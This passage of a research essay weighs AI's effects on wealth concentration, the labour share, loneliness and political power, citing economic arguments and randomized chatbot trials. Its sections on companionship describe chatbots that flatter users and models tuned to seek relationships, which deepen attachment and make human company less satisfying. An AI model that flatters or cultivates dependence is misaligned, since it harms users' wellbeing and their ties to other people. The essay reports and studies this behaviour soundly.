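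Poor countries would face a similar problem. Many have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that if production no longer needed workers, each country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it started with.

They make no claim about when any of this will happen. In a note added in January 2026, they define full automation as a state in which machines can produce everything, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work in such an economy, and their wages could even be very high. The claim concerns only the gap between owners and everyone else, so a worker could be better off than today and still own almost none of the world's wealth.

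### Where the accumulation might stop

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts much of this argument but not its conclusion. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he explains that an elasticity above 1 means that capital's share rises as capital grows, but not that it reaches 100 percent. Labour's share would vanish only if human work became worthless or capital kept growing faster than labour income forever.

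People add to their capital only while the return covers depreciation (the value equipment loses each year) and what savers want in exchange for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return falls towards 16 percent as capital grows, but never below it. If equipment loses 5 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the return needs to be only 8 percent, so capital grows without limit and the labour share falls towards zero.

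AI hardware loses value much faster than that, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. Albrecht considers 30 percent a year plausible. Savers would then need a 33 percent return, and in the same example they would stop adding capital once it had roughly doubled. The labour share would settle at just over half.

The result therefore depends heavily on the depreciation rate, but 30 percent fits chips better than it fits a whole economy, which also contains warehouses and power lines. Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for AI processors and report that 5 to 10 percent used to be the rule of thumb for capital in general. Chips also become obsolete because better ones arrive, and the better ones produce more for the same money, a gain my example ignores. Albrecht recognises that fast progress has opposing effects and says he doesn't know which would be larger.

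Albrecht also assumes in his benchmark that savers stay equally impatient however rich they become. If billionaires are willing to save at lower returns than other people, they will keep accumulating after everyone else has stopped, and the result will be closer to the one Trammell and Patel describe. Albrecht allows for this possibility too.

Land could set another limit, because robot factories and solar panels need space, and as good sites run out, each additional factory earns less. Trammell and Patel think this is a long way off, since owners of natural resources currently receive only about 5 percent of the world's income. But a shortage of land wouldn't necessarily help workers. If land became the bottleneck instead of labour, the income would go to landowners, as much of it did before the Industrial Revolution.

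The two sides also disagree about who would pay a tax on capital. Trammell and Patel want a steep worldwide tax. Albrecht replies that if savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will build less capital, which lowers the wages of everyone who works with it. His objection applies mainly while machines still need workers.

A different objection is that humans might not own the capital at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Piketty was wrong about the past, but his *Dos Capital* criticizes the essay for assuming, without saying so, a future in which the world still supports humanity. A reader who commented on the essay expected AI systems, which would know far more than human investors, to end up with nearly all the wealth. If either is right, inequality between human families would be a minor problem by comparison.

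Albrecht's argument is strong against the labour share falling to zero, but much weaker against it falling a long way. He accepts that capital's share could reach 70 or 80 percent, a far larger change than any that computers have caused. Trammell and Patel's mechanism would also be new by their own account of history, because it depends on capital no longer needing labour. It would pass the mechanism test, but only if AI raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 across most of the economy. Past estimates can't settle whether it will, because they describe machines that needed operators.

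### What the record-low labour share shows

The US labour share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The second-quarter figure was first published as 52.9 percent, but government statisticians have since revised the data. The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, uses a different measure and reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all income earned in the country. If that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

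The labour share was falling long before ChatGPT was released, so its decline is not simply the start of what Trammell and Patel describe. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, Barr said in a November speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a figure of 63.9 percent for early 2000. The share has fallen by about 11 percentage points in the 26 years since, and ChatGPT has existed for only the last four.

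Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the decline in the labour share largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring after the pandemic and investment in equipment. But he thinks AI is concentrating the gains in fewer firms. In the 1990s a few companies also profited first, before cheaper software spread and wages rose, but Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable. He also doesn't regard 50 percent as a floor for the labour share.

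There is also a theoretical reason for caution about the record low, since the labour share can fall even if machines still need people. If the elasticity has been below 1, as most estimates suggest, the growth of capital should have raised the labour share, so something else must have outweighed that effect. Automation can lower the share by increasing the weight of capital in production. In the example with one unit each of capital and labour, raising that weight, a, from 0.40 to 0.47 cuts the labour share from 60 to 53 percent at any elasticity. Weaker unions and globalisation can also lower it.

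The return on capital might be a better sign to watch. US net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. If labour is still a bottleneck, the return on this equipment should eventually drop sharply. If the return holds up while the stock of equipment multiplies, capital may be starting to need workers less. Profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2026. But a few companies with strong market power would also earn record profits, so margins alone can't show whether capital needs workers less.

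### Whether AI could narrow pay gaps

AI might also make incomes more equal. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which Barr describes, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, then did a second round of assignments with AI. AI cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. The people who had done worst without AI improved the most. Barr hopes AI could similarly give people without an expensive education access to tutoring and programming help, or let someone with a business idea manage without an accountant.

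Suppose one analyst writes ten reports a month and a weaker colleague writes five. With AI they write twelve and nine. If their employer pays by the report, the better analyst used to earn twice as much and now earns a third more. AI would have reduced the inequality between them, whereas computers increased inequality between professionals and clerks by helping professionals more.

However, the two analysts now produce 21 reports instead of 15, so an employer that needs only 15 could hire fewer people. An experiment that gives everyone the same assignments can't detect any such drop in hiring. Inexperienced workers should gain most from AI's help, yet in the payroll data, employment has fallen among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

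AI may also widen the gap between people who use it and people who don't. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. If AI mainly helps its users, the better educated will pull further ahead as a group, even if differences among lawyers or among analysts shrink. If it mainly replaces them, graduates' pay would fall and people in less exposed jobs could catch up.

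Narrower pay gaps would do little to reduce the concentration of wealth in the short run, because a pay rise adds to a household's wealth only as the household saves it. By contrast, a good quarter on the stock market can add trillions of dollars to the wealth of the top 1 percent.

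## Isolation: what AI does compared with television, the internet and social media

Critics accused television of keeping people at home long before chatbots existed. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam described how Americans had been joining fewer clubs and having friends over less often for decades. He guessed that television and other electronic entertainment caused about a quarter of the decline, and that about half came from less sociable generations replacing more sociable older ones. Such a guess is hard to check because the cause could run either way. Watching television every evening leaves less time for a club, but people may also watch more television because they don't belong to one.

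The internet soon raised similar concerns. In the mid-1990s, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet connections, then followed 169 people through their first year or two online. People who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, lost touch with some acquaintances, and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called their 1998 article "Internet Paradox" because people were using the internet mainly to communicate. In a 2002 follow-up, they reported that most of the harm had faded. They also studied a newer group of users, who generally gained social contact from being online. Outgoing people and those with plenty of social support did best, while people with little support did worse.

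One plausible reason for the change is that many more friends and relatives had gone online by then, so an hour on the internet was more likely to be spent with them. Having more users doesn't make a chatbot more social in this way, because family members who all sign up for ChatGPT are still talking to ChatGPT rather than to each other. The internet's history is therefore less reassuring about AI than it seems.

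People were also spending more time alone well before they had chatbots. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness, Americans spent an average of 285 minutes a day alone in 2003 and 309 in 2019, before the pandemic pushed the figure higher. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer found people say about 30 percent fewer words than they did two decades ago. ChatGPT came too late to have caused most of this, so the cause test depends on whether AI is adding to the trend.

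### Giving up Facebook and giving up ChatGPT

The closest comparison between AI and an older technology comes from deactivation experiments, which pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time with family and friends, but they also watched more television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. A rise of 0.09 would move an average person past about 4 percent of the population.) In a later and much larger trial before the 2020 election, giving up Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram by 0.04.

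Zhao, Wang and colleagues, including Kraut, who co-wrote "Internet Paradox", ran a similar trial on AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and anyone who kept to the full two weeks received an $80 bonus.

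Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. In-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations and people's sense of social support by 0.10. The two-week group also reported more social interactions each day, and the difference grew as the trial went on. The difference in time spent socialising grew too, but the average difference wasn't statistically significant.

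This is surprising because most participants weren't using ChatGPT for company. About 84 percent said they used it most for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A program that rewrites emails is less obviously a substitute for seeing friends than Facebook is.

The effect is small, however, and unequal dropout makes it less certain. In the two-week group, 85.9 percent of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent of the one-day group. At the two-week group's rate, 274 people in the one-day group would have completed it instead of 237. If the missing 37 had become less lonely and were too busy to answer, the one-day group would look lonelier than it was, and giving up AI would seem more helpful than it was.

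By a rough calculation, the missing 37 could account for the whole effect only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed, which is a large difference. But a difference of only about 0.1 would push the result past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they corrected for dropout, but such corrections can only use what the researchers already know about the people who left.

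The participants also reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew whether they had given up AI. Someone who has gone without ChatGPT for two weeks may expect their social life to have improved and answer accordingly. The researchers had the comparison group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, but participants still knew how long they had gone without it.

Mood and general well-being didn't improve significantly. The benefit may have been limited to people's social lives, or the trial may have been too small to detect anything more. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an improvement in mood as small as those from giving up Facebook or Instagram. The trials therefore don't show whether AI is better or worse for people than social media, but they suggest that both slightly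 reduce contact with other people.

AI's effect on loneliness may last longer than the early internet's. The families in Kraut's study recovered as the years passed, but there is no sign so far that ChatGPT's effect wears off with experience. When people stopped using it, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer, while the number of minutes they had spent on it each day made no difference to the drop. Starting dates were not assigned at random, so early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

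### When people stop asking each other for help

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI reduces contact by answering questions people would otherwise ask each other. A woman who wants a soup recipe might call her father, who would tell her how to make it and then ask about her job. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she gets the recipe without that conversation. She isn't trying to avoid her father, and missing one call is a trivial loss.

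Some participants described turning to people in place of AI during the two weeks without it, such as by asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But only 7.7 percent of written answers mentioned this, which is about 20 people at most. In 9.2 percent of answers, people credited having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. Researchers call this older explanation social displacement, in which time with a technology replaces time with other people. About 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives.

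In the trial, participants who gave up AI saw more people than the others did, and they reported working about as long. The trial therefore found no sign that AI saves people time at work that they then spend with friends, though that effect was just as plausible beforehand.

Earlier technologies had already weakened the habit of asking other people for help. Cookbooks replaced some calls to parents, and people with maps on their phones rarely need to ask strangers for directions. The trial blocked AI services but not the rest of the web, so participants could still look up a recipe. If its results are right, AI displaced some contact that search engines had not.

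A chatbot can respond to someone who asks whether an email to her boss sounds rude or what to do about a quarrel with her sister, questions for which a search engine is little use. It can also respond to most of the other questions she might once have asked a friend. Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier technologies also let people manage alone, but think AI could extend this to many more activities. If they are right, the harm fails the mechanism test but might pass the test of scale and speed, as we would expect on the amplifier view.

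### What happens to people who talk to AI for company

More people use AI for company than use companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent had used AI made for companionship. In France, 23 percent of people under 40 use an AI as a psychological support, friend or lover, according to CRÉDOC (2026), a research centre on living conditions.

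Talking to an AI companion seems to help at the time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that it relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the chatbot's manner made a large difference. A 15-minute conversation with a deliberately unhelpful bot had no effect, a helpful bot that showed no empathy reduced loneliness a little, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. People who talked to a companion every day for a week kept feeling less lonely after each conversation.

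That doesn't mean they were less lonely at the end of the week. Suppose that every evening a man rates his loneliness at 6 out of 10 before talking to his AI companion and at 5 afterwards, and is back at 6 by the next evening. A researcher who asks him before and after each conversation will record relief every day, but one who asks only at the beginning and end of the week will record no change.

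Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues tested whether a chatbot gives lasting relief from loneliness. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by around 9 percent among those who texted another student and by around 2 percent among those who talked to Sam. Writing in the journal worked as well as talking to Sam.

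Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in their journals. But students were more likely to return the empathy when their partner was human. Li suggests that a person talking to a chatbot never gets "the chance to give something back", and that people need to feel they matter to someone. This is a reasonable guess, but the human partners also differed from Sam in other ways, such as being someone the student might meet in person.

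Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. After three weeks, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in the health of their social lives. But only about 78 people remained in each group, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the ChatGPT trial.

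People who saw Replika as more humanlike also believed it had helped their relationships with family and friends more, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health showed no such pattern. People who sincerely say that a companion chatbot has improved their social lives may therefore be mistaken.

The largest of these trials found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a group of French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 people took part. Those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed. They ate dinner alone more often and spent less time in person with friends and family, even though on average they found the conversations pleasant.

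*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik's plan for analysing the trial, gave reasons before it began to expect either result. Talking to AI might help people put their worries into words and give them the confidence to see others, or it might encourage them to dwell on their problems and offer an easier alternative to human company. The results fit the second account better, but they don't show that the harm depended on AI. People in the comparison group didn't have to think about their problems every day. If daily reflection makes people brood, keeping a diary might have done some of the same harm.

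Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant harm in their trial could be very small. Guingrich and Graziano found no effect, but their group was about one-eightieth the size and could have missed a harm that small.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to one of nine ways of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants used text or one of two kinds of voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The first version of the paper reported several differences between these conditions. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant differences. Every group used a chatbot,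 so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

These results conflict much less once one looks at how long each trial lasted and what it compared AI with:

| Trial | Length | What people did instead | Loneliness with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes, or daily for a week | Talked to a person, watched videos or did something else | Lower straight after each conversation |
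| UBC Psychology | Two weeks | Wrote a daily sentence | About the same |
| UBC Psychology | Two weeks | Texted another student | Higher than with a human partner |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Played word games | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Carried on as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | Gave up AI assistants | Slightly higher |

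AI relieves loneliness for minutes or hours, but none of the trials that measured loneliness over two weeks or more found a lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues, whose participants talked to AI every weekday for four weeks, also found no benefit to psychological and social health. Two trials found harm, and they are more convincing together than separately because loneliness rose when researchers in France added AI conversations to people's lives and fell when researchers in the United States took AI away. But the French participants discussed personal matters while the Americans mostly used AI for practical tasks, so the two trials may have measured different effects.

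None of this settles how AI affects someone who has almost no other company. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that an AI companion might be more valuable to isolated older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely, but gives no comparison. For many of these people, the relevant comparison is with an evening of television rather than a conversation with a fellow student.

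### Longer studies and the people who drop out of them

Four weeks is a short time in a friendship, but researchers can hardly assign people to an AI companion for years. Longer studies instead follow people who choose how much to use AI, which makes it harder to tell what causes what. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference, but the people who chose to use the chatbot most did consistently worse. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already doing badly may have used it more.

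In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to examine whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Results on the better measure support the view that loneliness drives people to chatbots more than the view that chatbots make them lonely, although both could be true.

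For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, including romantic partners and therapists. They surveyed the same users again about 12 months later. Those who had stayed more socially engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for in-person contact, chatbot use was no longer significantly linked to well-being. This is consistent with AI companions doing harm by replacing human company.

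But the researchers measured in-person contact and chatbot use in the same survey, so they can't show which changed first. A student who moves to a city where they know nobody will see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps talk more to a chatbot, though the chatbot caused none of it. The estimated effect is also tiny. A user whose intensity of chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact.

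Only 439 of the original users, or 37 percent, answered the follow-up survey. The study would overstate how isolating chatbot companionship is if users who had made new friends lost interest and dropped out, and understate the harm if the most withdrawn users stopped answering. It used statistical methods to adjust for who responded, but with nearly two thirds of users missing, the results depend heavily on those methods.

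The randomized studies are therefore better evidence about the cause test, even though they are short. They support the claim that AI adds to loneliness in some circumstances, but not that it explains much of why people spend so much time alone.

### Whether a machine that answers is a new mechanism

In 1956, the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how viewers came to feel they knew the people on television. A presenter looked into the camera, chatted as if to a friend and came back at the same time every week. Horton and Wohl called this a parasocial relationship because the intimacy went only one way, with the viewer knowing a great deal about a presenter who didn't know the viewer existed.

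Kirk and colleagues use the same word for attachments to AI, which suggests continuity. But an AI companion replies, which can be called simulated reciprocity. The exchange has the form of a conversation between friends, but it can affect only the user's life. If Li is right that people need to give support as well as receive it, an AI companion has the same defect as a television presenter, however well it responds, because the user can't support either one.

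AI companions can even imitate a friend's need for care. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika users who became emotionally dependent partly because they saw the chatbot as having needs and feelings that they had to look after. Attachment to a television presenter forms differently, because a presenter can thank viewers for watching but can't tell one of them that he missed her. Tavani's objection about unique features still applies, though, so one has to show that the chatbot's replies themselves lead to some isolation that television could not have caused.

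In a month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, people using warmer versions of an AI model grew more attached to it while coming to like it less. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", for instance by having it joke, disclose things about itself or show an interest in the user. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people using the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month.

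Psychologists describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from gambling and drug use. Kirk and colleagues also compare the milder form to heavy use of smartphones and social media. A person can scroll through posts for an hour without enjoying them, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a new mechanism.

Research on flattery offers a better candidate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,364 people. Three groups discussed personal problems every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. People whose chatbot agreed with them rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one.

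The researchers also asked people how well they felt understood by the AI and by the people in their lives. Users of the neutral chatbot rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the AI, while users of the agreeable one rated them only 0.13 points higher. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

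Television could make a viewer's friends seem dull, but it couldn't compete with them at listening to her problems. A chatbot can, because it responds to her particular problems and never gets tired or needs her to listen in return. This harm therefore depends on the chatbot's ability to reply, just as falling wages in Korinek and Suh's account depend on AI's ability to do every new task. On the evidence so far, the case that simulated reciprocity passes the mechanism test is stronger than the case that help-seeking displacement does.

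The finding is limited in both size and scope. Satisfaction with other people's company dropped by a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and over the three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one. The main comparison was also with another chatbot, so it measures the effect of flattery rather than of AI in general. A developer could in principle make the model less agreeable without making it less useful.

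Flattery is not new either. Kings had courtiers who agreed with everything they said, which presumably made honest friends less appealing. Now anyone with a phone can get the same kind of agreement from an AI for little or no money. Someone who holds the amplifier view could say that this is another example of Johnson's point about computers, because the technology has made something old effortless. Someone who thinks the mechanism is new could reply that courtiers had their own interests and kings knew they did.

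Developers have a commercial reason to keep the flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Broadcasters also made whatever kept people watching, but they had to show the same programme to millions of viewers, while a chatbot can agree with each user separately.

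## Whether the three effects strengthen one another

AI's effects on wealth, work and isolation could pass the cohesion test if they lead to one another. Governments would then have a practical reason to treat them as one risk, because stopping an insurer from replacing its clerks with AI, for example, would reduce all three harms.

The evidence for the proposed links is very uneven:

| Proposed link | Evidence |
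|---|---|
| Losing work makes people lonelier | Fairly good, but the size is uncertain and loneliness can also lead to unemployment |
| Losing work moves income to owners | Good for past automation, unclear for AI so far |
| Losing work costs people political power | A plausible argument and a mixed record from oil states |
| Isolation weakens unions and politics | Very thin |

### A village without work

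The best-known study of unemployment in a community comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village built around a textile factory that closed during the Great Depression. Lazarsfeld (1932) reports in *An unemployed village* that by 1932 only 80 of the village's 1,500 inhabitants had work. He and his colleagues handed out clothes, ran a sewing class and arranged free medical consultations to get to know people without seeming like reporters.

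*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes a village where the factory had been the centre of social life. One man had preferred working there to being a cobbler, who sits all day with "the same two or three people". After the factory closed, the villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49 percent in two years, even though the library had stopped charging and acquired more books. The theatre club had trouble getting anyone to act.

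It's hard to tell how much of this came from losing work and how much from losing money, since families were living on about a quarter of normal wages. The villagers Lazarsfeld classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month, while those he classed as "broken" had 23. Jahoda and her colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to an unemployed person in a town where most people work, because nearly everyone in Marienthal was unemployed. Most people who lose work to AI today live in places where most people still have jobs.

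Jahoda's later explanation was that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, regular contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, status and a reason to be active. If she was right, unemployment benefit replaces only part of what a dismissed clerk loses. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) tested her explanation in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*.

Paul and colleagues combined many earlier studies and found that unemployed people reported less social contact than employed people, by 0.39 standard deviations. That gap is about twice the increase in face-to-face contact found in a trial where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. The comparison is loose because the trial assigned people at random, while people with and without jobs may differ in many other ways.

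People without jobs don't always have little social contact. Students reported more social contact than unemployed people, and homemakers reported about as much as employed people. Retired people had even less contact than the unemployed, yet *The impact of retirement on loneliness in Europe* (Guthmuller, Heger and colleagues, 2024) found that retiring reduces loneliness in the long run. Retirement is usually expected and comes with a pension, so part of the harm of unemployment may come from losing a job unwillingly or from being short of money.

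### Whether loneliness follows job loss

*Does unemployment lead to greater levels of loneliness?* (Morrish and Medina-Lara, 2021) reviewed 37 studies, all of which linked unemployment with more loneliness. The most consistent results suggested that unemployed people were at least 40 percent more likely to report being lonely. But only seven of the studies followed people over time, and none met all the reviewers' quality criteria. Some of these seven found that loneliness rose after people lost their jobs, and others found that lonely people were more likely to become unemployed.

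Job loss and loneliness could reinforce each other if each makes the other more likely. *Understanding the effect of loneliness on unemployment* (Morrish, Mujica-Mota and Medina-Lara, 2022) used a British survey to estimate that frequent loneliness raised the probability of being out of work by 17.5 percentage points, and that unemployment had a smaller effect on loneliness. The 17.5-point estimate is probably too high. It counts people who were too ill to work as unemployed, and illness can also make people lonely. It also includes people who were first recorded as lonely in the survey's second round, when unemployment was measured, so some of them may have lost their jobs before they became lonely.

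An Australian study, *Predictors of male loneliness across life stages*, found no significant difference in loneliness between employed and unemployed men after accounting for their friendships, how often they saw people and other circumstances. This is weaker evidence against a link between unemployment and loneliness than it seems. If a clerk becomes lonely because he loses his job and sees fewer people, comparing him only with employed men who see equally few people hides that effect of unemployment.

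Better evidence comes from Marienthal itself. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2022) describes a programme that began in October 2020 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes the old factory village, and offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The order in which people started was random, so those who started first could be compared fairly with those still waiting. In the 2025 version of the study, Kasy and Lehner report that the jobs improved people's economic and non-economic well-being but not their physical health. They also found signs that, before starting work, participants already felt better and more socially included than similar people in other towns. Daily contact with colleagues can't explain that early improvement, but the prospect of a job might.

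Losing work probably makes some people lonelier, but this explains very little of today's loneliness. Suppose AI keeps 20 out of every 1,000 young people out of work, and that 20 percent of employed and 28 percent of unemployed people are lonely. The lost work would then add fewer than two lonely people per 1,000. If AI kept 300 out of work, it would add 24.

### When states and firms no longer need people

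Job loss could also reduce people's power, since part of it comes from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to governments as well as employers. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate its citizens and to avoid treating them too badly. If AI did their work, those reasons would weaken.

Suppose the insurer saves money by using AI to do clerks' work, and spends part of the savings on lobbying for lower taxes and looser rules. The state collects less tax from the clerks and more from the insurer, so it has more reason to listen to the insurer. This can happen without anyone planning it or the AI seeking power.

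Kulveit and colleagues think even generous benefits could make the problem worse. If the state taxes AI companies and uses the money to support the clerks, the clerks escape poverty but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, based on countries that live off oil or minerals. They think powerful institutions look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the institutions' power. A government funded by oil gains little by building schools, and one funded by AI companies would gain little too. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

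But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can later withdraw these benefits, and that surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolt hopeless.

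Norway is a harder case for them because it is a rich democracy with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per person. They answer that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but well-established democracies did not. That finding is a good reason to worry about autocracies and weak democracies, but it also suggests that a country with strong institutions could share the wealth from AI.

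Oil wealth doesn't have to leave citizens without work either. Before oil prices crashed in 2014, Gulf states widely guaranteed their citizens public jobs, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026). They did this despite having little economic need for so many employees. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, and many young people would rather wait for a government job than take a private one.

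None of these countries fully tests the argument, because they all still need people. Norway gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and oil can't replace teachers or soldiers.

### Votes, law and ownership

People also have protections that don't depend on their work. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet governments pay them pensions, partly because they vote and have a legal right to the money. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not anyone needs their labour, but this protects few people well as long as the richest tenth of US households own most of the stock.

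Welfare states have also grown when workers' bargaining power was falling. The share of US workers in unions fell from about a third in the 1950s to about a tenth today, but the government created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965 and expanded health coverage again in 2010. This shows that social protection doesn't simply follow union strength. The evidence is weaker for a world with almost no jobs, because employers needed workers throughout those decades.

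Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or influence may protest, form parties or demand new laws, and he thinks scenarios that leave out such conflict are unlikely to come true as written. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion against it. Both responses seem possible, and the history of oil states suggests the outcome depends heavily on a country's existing institutions.

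### Isolation and political life

A worker who complains about her boss to a chatbot may never learn that her colleagues have the same complaint. If that happened often, isolation could weaken unions and so help owners keep more of the gains from AI. This is plausible, but little of the available evidence bears on it.

Marienthal shows that people can withdraw from politics when they lose their jobs. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members between 1927 and 1931, although unemployed members paid almost nothing. Subscriptions to its serious newspaper fell by 60 percent, while those to a lighter paper fell by only 27 percent, even though the lighter paper cost the unemployed more. Only seven of the Young Socialist Workers' 37 members were unemployed, although hardly anyone in the village had work.

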